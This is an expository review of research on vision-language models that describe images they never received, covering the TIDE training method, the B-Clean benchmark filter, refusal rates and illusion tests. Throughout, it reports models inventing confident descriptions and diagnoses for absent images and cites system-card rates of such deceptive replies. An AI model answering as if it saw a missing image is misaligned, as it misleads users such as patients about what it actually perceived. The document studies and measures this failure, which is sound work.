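Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the quantity that training minimises. For each example, the model gives the correct answer some probability, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is in bits: a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/4 costs two. Writing $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer, the average penalty, or loss, of a model with weights $\theta$ is

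$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right].$$

Let $H(A \mid Q)$ be the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question. Let $H(A \mid Q, V)$ be the uncertainty that remains after that person has seen the picture too, for example because it is blurry. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

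which is the amount that the picture adds to what the question has already revealed about the answer.

Their first proposition is that the best model that ignores the image has a loss exactly $I(A; V \mid Q)$ above that of the best model that uses it. The proof is short. Suppose the true answers to some input have frequencies $p(a)$ and a model predicts $r(a)$. Its expected loss is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 r(a) = H(p) + \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}.$$

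The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = p$. The best possible prediction therefore matches the true frequencies, and its loss is their entropy, $H(p)$. A model that uses the image can match $p(a \mid q, v)$, which gives a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$. A model that ignores the image has to make the same prediction for every image paired with the same question, so it can at best match $p(a \mid q)$, which gives a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference between the two losses is $I(A; V \mid Q)$.

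Take the question "What colour is the banana?" and suppose that the answer is "yellow" for 95% of the pictures and "green" for the rest, with the picture always settling which. The best model that uses the image has a loss of zero. The best model that ignores it always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95, and its loss is

$$0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

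If half the bananas were green, ignoring the image would add one bit to the model's loss. Pairing each question with two pictures that have different answers pushes the added loss towards one bit. Goyal and colleagues argued that the answers had to become less predictable from each question, so evening them out across the whole dataset would not help. By their measure, the pairing raised the entropy of the answers within each type of question by 56%.

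About three quarters of the 0.29 bits comes from the one banana in twenty that is green. The image-ignoring model's loss is 4.3 bits on each green banana and only 0.07 on each yellow one, so if a training set has hardly any green bananas, using the image would hardly reduce the average loss.

A request such as "Describe this picture" reveals almost nothing, so a model that ignored the image would pay heavily for its description as a whole. But models write one token at a time, and the cost divides up in the same way:

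$$I(A; V \mid Q) = \sum_i I(t_i; V \mid Q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Using the image may save a model many bits in predicting the word "bananas". Once that word is in the text, the image again saves only 0.29 bits in predicting their colour. Ordinary training on captions therefore strongly rewards using the image to identify objects but only weakly rewards using it to determine their typical properties, even though both appear in the same sentence.

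The proposition is exact, but it does not show that real models ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues note only that the loss cannot rule out such a model when $I(A; V \mid Q)$ is small, not that training produces one. Ignoring the image still adds 0.29 bits to the loss, and a flexible model with enough examples could learn to avoid that increase. The increase also varies greatly between subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five large models with and without images, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents and by about 1 point on a medical exam benchmark. The same model could read documents closely and answer the medical questions from the question text alone.

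### Why training may favour the text

Training can settle on the text even when using the image is slightly better. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from text first. Most vision-language models start from a language model that has read an enormous amount of text and may already give "yellow" a probability of 0.95 for the color of a banana. Training corrects the score for "yellow" in proportion to the missing probability, which is 0.05, so ordinary bananas teach the new visual part of the model very little.

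*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, tested whether training on text first has this kind of effect. They took five versions of a small model that had trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text. Each then received the same further training, half on text and half on captioned images. The part of the network that processes only image vectors started from random weights in every version, so differences in it could not come from its own earlier training. The longer the model had trained on text alone, the weaker the activity in this part became, and the less attention the text positions gave to the image. The researchers call this "vision laziness".

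Attention is only a rough measure of use, since a little attention to the right patch might be enough. The effect on test scores was also much smaller in the larger experiment. With models of 13.5 billion parameters and the same total amount of image data, introducing images after 60% of training instead of from the start lowered the average score on visual questions from 41.4 to 40.7. So training on language first makes a model less likely to use images, but training on both from the start does not solve the problem. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models do much worse than their own visual encoders at classifying images and estimating depth. In such cases, the encoder has extracted the information and the rest of the model fails to use it.

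### Inputs that training never included

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Ahmed and colleagues extend the word to cases where a model gets an unrelated picture and answers as if it were the right one. Their second proposition tries to explain both cases.

Standard training examples generally pair a picture with a question about it, although some datasets include unanswerable questions. A model produces probabilities for any input, including a black rectangle, but the loss is averaged only over the training examples. Two models that behave identically on those examples therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to a black rectangle with "I can't see anything" and the other describes a chest X-ray.

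Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that usually come with such a question. With $\varnothing$ for the missing image and $\hat p(v \mid q)$ for the model's learned expectation about pictures,

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_{v} \hat p(v \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, v),$$

where the sum runs over the possible pictures. If one kind of picture is far likelier than the rest, it dominates the sum. In effect, the model then fills in the likeliest image and answers about that.

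This second step is an assumption about how models generalise, and the proof does not support it. The proof shows only that the loss does not constrain the model's behaviour here.

The assumption is also hard to test from answers alone. If the model's expectations about pictures are accurate, averaging over possible pictures gives exactly $p(a \mid q)$, the same prediction as a model that never considers pictures. In the banana example, the model answers "yellow" 95% of the time whether it averages over pictures or answers from the question alone. Either route could also explain the alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues found in medical mirages. People tend to publish scans that show something wrong, so the likeliest scan shows disease, and the text that comes with those scans mentions disease too. Telling the two routes apart requires evidence from inside the model.

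### Teaching a model to decline

The remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose, TIDE, has two stages, one for each proposition.

The first stage is meant to make ignoring the image costly. Take a question $q$ with its correct answer $a$, its own picture $v_0$ and $K-1$ other pictures. The contrast loss in their theory is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p_\theta(a \mid q, v_k)}\right].$$

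The added loss term is low when the right picture makes the right answer much more probable than the other pictures do. A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability with every picture, so the fraction is $1/K$ and the loss is $\log K$, or about 2.3 bits with five pictures. A model that uses the image can do better whenever $I(A; V \mid Q)$ is above zero. This leads to the theorem that no model that ignores the image can be optimal once this term is added to the ordinary loss.

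When they trained a model with this contrast in a preliminary study, however, its mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The contrast only compares pictures with one another, so it does not affect what the model does when no picture is valid. The first stage in the main experiments uses a different loss, which compares the model's internal vector for the question with its vectors for five candidate sets of pictures and does not use the answer. The theorem does not cover this loss. Training with it alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 45.0% to 72.6%.

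In the second stage, which is much simpler, the model sees each training question four times: with its own picture, with a blank one, with a wrong picture from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say) and with a wrong picture from a different domain. It learns to give the usual answer in the first case and to decline to answer in the other three. *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (2020) had used a related idea, training a system to judge whether a picture was relevant to the question before answering. In the preliminary study, the second stage alone did as well as both stages together, so it probably accounts for most of the benefit.

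The main test had 1,000 new questions from ten domains, each with the same four kinds of picture. Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training), for a total of 15 configurations. The mirage rate is the share of blank and wrong pictures for which the model answered as if it had the right one. It fell in every configuration. Before TIDE, it ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%, and afterwards from 2.9% to 18.1%. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the responses using a caption of the picture supplied. It was too strict, as human annotators who checked 420 responses found fewer mirages than it did. But they still found a large drop for the model they checked, from 39.4% to 11.8%.

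For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four seeds show where the improvement came from and what it cost:

| Picture supplied | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Fails to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row does not show how widely the results varied. Across the four seeds, the model failed to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions that came with the right picture, and the seeds with the fewest mirages had the most of these refusals. Much of this variation comes from how readily each version declines to answer. Both trained refusals begin with the same token. Lowering that token's score in one version cut wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

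### Better perception or better checking?

A model that has learned to decline to answer when given the wrong picture must be using something in the picture. By the functional definition, it perceives at least whether the picture fits the question, but it may still not perceive the answer.

Some of the checking that the models learned is clearly very shallow. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only the right pictures and blank ones, mirages on blank pictures disappeared because the model had learned to recognise a black rectangle. When given a wrong picture, it still answered as if the picture were right about 91.6% of the time.

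A model trained on all four kinds of picture checks the image more thoroughly, and it learns more than a general readiness to refuse. In a control experiment, the model learned the same refusal sentence from unanswerable questions about valid pictures, but its mirage rate stayed at 77.3%, so it needed wrong pictures to learn from. Blurring the right picture also made a TIDE-trained model decline more often, as one would expect if its decision depended on what was visible.

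There is much less evidence that the models see more in the pictures they accept. TIDE left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy almost unchanged on MMStar (56.7%, from 56.3%) and on HallusionBench, a benchmark that tests whether answers depend on the image (56.7%, from 56.2%). A separate program that scores how well a picture matches a question, and blocks the reply if the score is low, cannot improve the model's perception. Yet it cut the original model's mirage rate to 6.0%, the same as TIDE. TIDE was better only at deciding when to answer. It kept more correct answers (45.4% against 38.4%), and on most other models it prevented more mirages than the program at the same rate of wrongful refusals. Most of the remaining mirages are also on wrong pictures from the same domain, such as a different patient's X-ray, where spotting the error takes attention to detail.

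Another reason refusals are poor evidence of perception is that they depend on how the model is prompted and trained. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions that their pictures could not answer. Moving an instruction about refusing from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered in 13.7% to 23.6% of cases, though the picture and the question were the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 88–95%, with no detectable change in accuracy on MMMU. In some of the trained models, up to a third of the responses mixed a refusal with an attempted answer, which suggests that the model had not recognised that the evidence was missing.

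A hypothetical model could check the picture for a banana without perceiving the banana's colour. It says "yellow" if it finds one and declines otherwise, so it would decline on blank pictures and pictures of cars. On the right pictures it would be correct 95% of the time. Its only extra loss in TIDE's second stage would be the original 0.29 bits on the quarter of examples that have the right picture, or 0.07 bits per example. It would also do well on a test that removes the image to see whether the answer changes, because it would then decline, even though the colour in the picture had never affected its answer.

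A picture of a green banana would immediately expose a model that ignores the image and assumes bananas are yellow. TIDE's wrong pictures cannot do this because the question does not apply to them. Goyal and colleagues collected suitable pictures in 2016, for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.

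## What happens when the image is removed?

The easiest way to find out what a model can say without an image is to remove the image and ask the same question. Asadi and colleagues did this with some of the strongest models of late 2025. They asked about pictures that did not exist and counted how often the models described them anyway. They also ran standard benchmarks without the images and measured how far the scores fell.

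### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 questions written as if an image were attached, with ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates, handwritten notes and paintings. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, received only the text of each question. On average, they answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt.

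Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. GPT-5 identified a slide as kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed the expected microscopic features. When asked to name a celestial object, three models gave three different answers: Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Because the answers vary, they look more like samples from the pictures that usually accompany such questions than descriptions of one particular picture retrieved for each question. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that mirages arise through this kind of sampling.

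The 60% figure is a little less reliable than the examples. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the replies and asked it only whether each one mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. They counted every other reply as a mirage, which would include a general textbook answer that described no picture.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through an API, but the attachment line removed most of that advantage. A mirage rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt.

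To find out what the invented medical images tend to show, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image: a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They asked about each kind 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common single answers, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

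The prompt probably contributed to this, because it included a statement that one image was attached and a request for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose. The experiment also covered only one model, and it does not show that Gemini 3 Pro overdiagnoses disease in real scans. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray was normal.

The skew still matters for anyone whose upload fails. Suppose a person tries to send a photograph of a mole, the file never arrives, and the model replies that the mole looks like melanoma. If the person does have melanoma, the diagnosis is correct, and they cannot tell from the reply that the model had no photograph.

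### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The other three were MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and two sets of questions about videos, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For each model and benchmark they divided the accuracy without images, $A_0$, by the accuracy with images, $A_1$:

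$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_0}{A_1}.$$

GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA is a typical case. It answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.8% (456 of 1,042) without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

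These ratios don't correct for guessing. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. If we subtract 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores, the ratio falls to 23.8 / 41.5, or 0.57. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, where the test has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that read every scan perfectly and guessed at random without one would have a mirage score of 0.5, and a model that guessed the same way but read scans less accurately would have a higher score.

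The study also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them, which means it was more than half of accuracy with images. But some of the counts that the researchers report elsewhere, for a filter they built, contradict this. In those counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a ratio of 0.47. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and 77.8%, a ratio of 0.49. The two sets of figures may come from separate runs. Either way, the general finding is better supported than the claim that it holds for every model and benchmark.

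The benchmark prompts required models to answer from the image. Five of the six also required them to choose exactly one answer, and the VQA-RAD prompt required an answer of one to three words. A model that noticed the missing image would therefore have had to break an instruction to mention it. The scores are good evidence of how much the text reveals about the answers, but poor evidence of how readily a model would pretend to see an image.

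The prompts also named the dataset. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt included a sentence naming the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the structure of these datasets, or even some test questions, from public data. This is plausible, but a name such as MicroVQA also reveals that the questions concern microscope images. A prompt that described the subject without naming the dataset would help distinguish these explanations. Whatever the reason, naming the dataset accounts for part of the headline ratios.

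Earlier attempts to filter out questions that text-only models could solve had only limited success. MMMU-Pro was filtered this way, but GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of its questions correctly without images.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer such questions from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set. On a private test set, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

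The language model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably did not see the questions in its original training. It must have learned from the 100,000 examples which findings the questions usually ask about, which answers tend to be right and how wrong options are usually worded. The test questions came from the same source and followed the same patterns. The radiologists were trained to read X-rays and had not studied those examples.

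The small model never received an X-ray, so a score at or below its own cannot by itself show that a system reads X-rays. All the leading multimodal models in the comparison scored below it. Their low scores don't show that they ignored the X-rays, because the radiologists, who did look at them, also scored below the small model. A system can use an image and still score lower than one that has learned patterns in the exam.

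The small model also wrote explanations that mentioned visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A reader therefore could not have told from the explanations that the model had not seen the images.

### Answering normally and being told to guess

To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image and using the ordinary prompt, which did not mention that anything was missing. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason.

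When told to guess, GPT-5.1 scored lower than it did with the ordinary prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher when told to guess in 5, and the same in 2. If the two prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur about once in 1,100 tries.

The result looks odd because the model had no information about the image in either condition. An invented picture cannot supply facts about the real one, since everything in it comes from the question and the model's weights. The ordinary prompt must therefore have led GPT-5.1 to make better use of the text. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark under the ordinary prompt, while an instruction to guess makes it rely on more obvious reasoning.

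There are more ordinary explanations. A model told to guess may put in less effort, or the request for a written reason may have changed how it chose its answer. The extra instruction changed several things at once, and the researchers acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. A useful further test would be to tell the model that the image is missing but ask it to work as carefully as it would on a real exam.

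Whatever the mechanism, screening a benchmark by asking models to guess will miss questions that they can answer without the images when prompted as usual. MicroVQA may be an example. This kind of check had been used to remove its language shortcuts, and GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without the images.

The comparison also complicates all tests that remove an image, because accuracy changed even though the available visual information did not. Some of the difference between runs with and without images could likewise arise because the presence of any picture, whatever it shows, changes the model's behavior. Replacing the right picture with an irrelevant one of the same kind controls for this better than leaving an empty space.

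### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make benchmark comparisons fairer. Every model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The experimenters then delete each question that at least one model got right and test all the models, with images, on the rest. Optionally, they can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions, along with any training set, and use it to find more questions to delete.

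They applied the filter, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. It removed about three quarters of the questions each time. That sounds like a devastating verdict on the benchmarks, but guesses remove questions too. If three models choose at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 0.488.$$

So the filter would delete about 49% of a five-option benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers. MMMU-Pro, which the study describes as a four-option benchmark, would lose about 58%. The table compares these baselines with the actual removals and shows each model's accuracy with images before and after filtering.

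| Benchmark | Removed | Removed by three random guessers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 48.8% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 48.8% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 57.8% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

The number of questions removed is well above what luck alone would produce, so the text does help. But it also grows with the number of models. If ten models guessed at random on a five-option benchmark, at least one would be right on about 89% of the questions, and those would be removed. The same caution applies to a figure from Ahmed and colleagues, who found that for 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

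One can learn more from how far the models' correct answers overlap. Suppose that the text of certain MicroVQA questions gives away the answer and that the rest are impossible without the image. All three models should then tend to get the same questions right. With complete overlap, the filter would have removed only 44.9% of the benchmark, which is the share that the best of the three answered correctly without images. If a success by one model were instead unrelated to a success by another, the filter would have removed

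$$1 - (1-0.438)(1-0.449)(1-0.321) = 0.79.$$

The filter actually removed 77.0% of the questions, very close to the figure expected if successes were unrelated. On this benchmark, the text seems to make the right option somewhat more likely across a broad range of questions, rather than revealing the answers to a fixed group of them. If so, chance largely determines which questions the filter deletes, and a second run would probably delete a different set. Successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the filter removed 74.3% and 75.3% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% expected if successes were unrelated.

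GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Only 240 questions were left, so it got 37 right where chance predicts 48, and a random guesser would do that badly about one time in twenty. This is modest statistical evidence for a below-chance score, but the filtering gives good reason to expect one. The filter keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, and in many of these, general knowledge or the wording will suggest a wrong option. If one of those models ignored the image and always gave the same answers, it would score zero on the filtered set, because the filter had removed every question it got right.

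A low score after filtering can thus mean that the model ignored the image, that it used the image but the prior outweighed it, or that it could not make out the relevant detail. Questions whose official answer is wrong are also likely to remain after filtering, because models will seldom give that answer. Asadi and colleagues describe the remaining questions as a test of visual understanding, but on MicroVQA they are also questions that these three models' priors led them to answer incorrectly.

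MMMU-Pro gives a very different result. Of the questions left after filtering, the models answered 67% to 73% correctly with images, though none had answered any of these questions correctly without them. Random guessing would give 25%. This is strong evidence that the models got something useful from the images on those questions.

The changes in ranking are less impressive. The researchers take them as a sign that non-visual answers had distorted the original order, but on both benchmarks where the order changed, the models that swapped places were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had similar scores after filtering. They were only 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten). Asadi and colleagues do warn that the filtered scores depend on which models were used for filtering and should not be compared with the scores of other models.

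### What a correct answer without the image leaves open

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, so for some of its correct answers, either the image or the other information it had may have been enough.

The scores do limit how many answers could fall into this group. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% of MicroVQA right with images and 43.8% without, so it must have answered at least 17.7% of the questions correctly only when the image was there. For the rest of its correct answers with images, up to 43.8% of the benchmark, the comparison does not show whether the image contributed to all, some or none of them.

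Asadi and colleagues write in their discussion, "We do not claim that models never use images". They conclude that current benchmarks often cannot distinguish visual understanding from good inference without vision. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages inside models, faces the same difficulty. It labels a reply as a mirage by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, and calls this label a proxy because nobody can tell from the output alone that a model ignored an image it had.

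A system may be basing its reasoning on images even if its answers to a type of question have much the same distribution with and without them. Asadi and colleagues suggest at one point that such a system is by definition not doing so. But suppose two models are asked the colour of the banana in each of 100 photographs, 95 of yellow bananas and 5 of green ones. A model that perceives every colour perfectly will answer "yellow" 95 times and "green" 5 times. A model that receives no photographs and picks its answers in proportion to how common the colours are will produce about the same totals, although only the first model's answers depend on the photographs. To see the difference, one has to compare the answers photograph by photograph.

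### Which models say that the image is missing?

Ideally, a model without an image would say so. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. They had removed or revised any questions that could be answered from the text alone. Without the images, average accuracy still fell only from 35.5% to 21.0%. The models said that the image was missing and withheld an answer in 9.2% of replies, though how often they did this varied enormously from model to model.

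Individual models varied widely around that average. Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so on roughly half the questions, and together they account for 57% of all such replies. The median model did so on less than 4% of questions, and Claude Opus 5 did so on none of 1,116.

The models noticed the missing image more often than these numbers show. The prompt asked for an analysis and a final answer, and a reply that mentioned the missing image but then guessed was not counted as noticing. In some comparisons, the questions also appeared slightly differently in the two runs. Neither point explains why models with the same instructions differed so much.

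The refusals affect what one can conclude from a fall in accuracy. Asadi and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the difference between scores with and without images, as a better measure of visual understanding than accuracy alone. Five of the models that Han and colleagues tested show what can go wrong:

| Model | With images | Without images | Fall in points | Said image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
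| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 23.5 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 33.8 | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 19.7 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 24.2 | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.7 | 0.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did about equally well with images, but Astra's score fell ten points more when the images were removed. Much of that difference may be due to Astra being less willing to guess, rather than relying more on the images. Astra declined to answer 536 questions because the image was missing, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. If it had guessed on those questions and got a fifth of them right, its score without images would have been about 29%, and its fall would have been about 24 points, nearly the same as Gemini's.

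By contrast, Intern-S1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed without the images. This could mean that it ignored the images when it had them, or that it used them too poorly for them to help.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of photographs of the same scene. The tasks were to judge whether the two photographs were consistent with each other, identify which of two objects was closer to a third, and count objects. The experimenters then left out the photographs and recorded how often each model explicitly stated that it could not answer without them.

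Without the photographs, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 refused all 300 consistency questions and 293 of the 300 distance questions, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions, which were just as impossible to answer. Qwen3-VL, a model of about the same size, refused none of the 1,300 questions.

On the consistency task, Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 50.3% to zero when the photographs were removed. Despite this drop, there is no sign that the photographs had helped, because half of the pairs were consistent and guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-VL scored 49.3% with the photographs and 50.0% without them, so the two models were equally poor at the task and differed only in how they responded when the photographs were missing.

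The wording of the tasks may explain why Gemma 4 refused selectively. All three prompts prescribed a format, but only the counting prompt asked for a single integer and "no explanation". A model that follows this instruction cannot report that the photograph is missing. Suhas and colleagues did not vary the wording to test this, but OpenAI has found a similar effect in its own models.

OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measured how often its models gave a deceptive reply, such as an answer based on a chart that was not there. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, gives a rate of 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for replying that it could not complete them. Some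 of these tasks were requests with an important part removed, such as a question about an absent image, so the training closely resembled the test.

The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the company split the questions by how strictly they prescribed the form of the answer:

| Prompts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
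| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed instructions in some prompts, such as "Only output an integer", instead of declining to answer. This accounts for part of the increase. But the rate also rose by 20 points on the lenient prompts, where a strict format was not the obstacle, so GPT-5.2 had become generally more willing to answer without an image. Meanwhile, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest in most conversations even as it becomes less honest in the rare ones where an image is missing.

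OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again estimates deception from prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. These estimates help show how often people encounter deception, but missing images are too rare in ordinary use to affect them much. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview tracks "input hallucination" among other failures, and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Han and colleagues provide the newest outside figures for a range of models. Their results suggest that OpenAI's models have improved again, with the share of replies that note the missing image rising from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

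An entirely missing image is the easiest case to notice. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made questions unanswerable in subtler ways, such as masking part of a picture, cropping it, darkening it or adding a contradiction. In the part of their test based on MMMU, GPT-5 declined to answer only 4.9% of the unanswerable questions under ordinary prompting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. A strongly worded warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised these figures to 37.2% and 41.7%, but it also lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that the models were more likely to abstain when the evidence was absent than when it was damaged or contradictory. In the latter cases, the models tended to reconcile the conflicting evidence and answer anyway.

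## What happens when the image contradicts what the model remembers?

A counterfactual image has been altered to show something other than what memory or general knowledge predicts, such as a purple banana. When a model is asked what color the banana is, its answer shows whether it relied on the image ("purple") or on memory ("yellow").

When a model gives the same answer after a picture is edited, such as calling a purple banana yellow, memory may have outweighed the new colour, or the model may not have detected it. To tell which happened, experimenters need a matched control with the same visual change but without the familiar pattern that could trigger recall. A plain purple patch would work here. If the model can name the colour of the patch but not of the banana, poor colour vision is not the explanation.

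### Circles that really do differ

The Ebbinghaus illusion shows two equal circles, one inside a ring of large circles and the other inside a ring of small ones. To most people, the circle among the large ones looks smaller. Explanations of this famous figure nearly always say that the two circles are equal. A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Are the two orange circles the same size?" may have compared the circles in the image, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the standard answer.

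Sun and colleagues tested this by making the circles really differ. Their collection, VI-Probe, covers 27 classic illusions: 11 of size or length, 7 of brightness or colour and 9 of orientation. For each illusion, they drew original pictures, for which the standard answer is right. They also drew versions altered at ten different strengths, which make that answer wrong. Both kinds have matched controls without the elements that cause the illusion. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the controls show two orange circles with no rings.

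The researchers asked 15 models about every picture twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different. A model got credit for a picture only if both answers were right. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

On the Ebbinghaus figure, GPT-5 was right about all the originals and none of the altered pictures. Without the rings, it was right about 83% of the unequal pairs, so it could detect most of the differences, but not when the rings were there. In another test, the researchers kept the rings and removed the two orange circles inside them. GPT-5 still answered every time that the two circles were the same size. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" as a final answer, so GPT-5 had little room to object, but the "yes" it gave is the standard answer for the complete figure.

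### The illusion multiplier

To summarise such results across all 27 illusions, Sun and colleagues compare two falls in accuracy. Let $A_O$ and $A_P$ be a model's accuracy on original and altered illusions, and $A_{OC}$ and $A_{PC}$ its accuracy on the matching controls. The illusion multiplier is

$$R = \frac{|A_O - A_P|}{|A_{OC} - A_{PC}| + 0.001},$$

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. GPT-5 fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, so

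$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} = \frac{87.27}{44.31} = 1.97.$$

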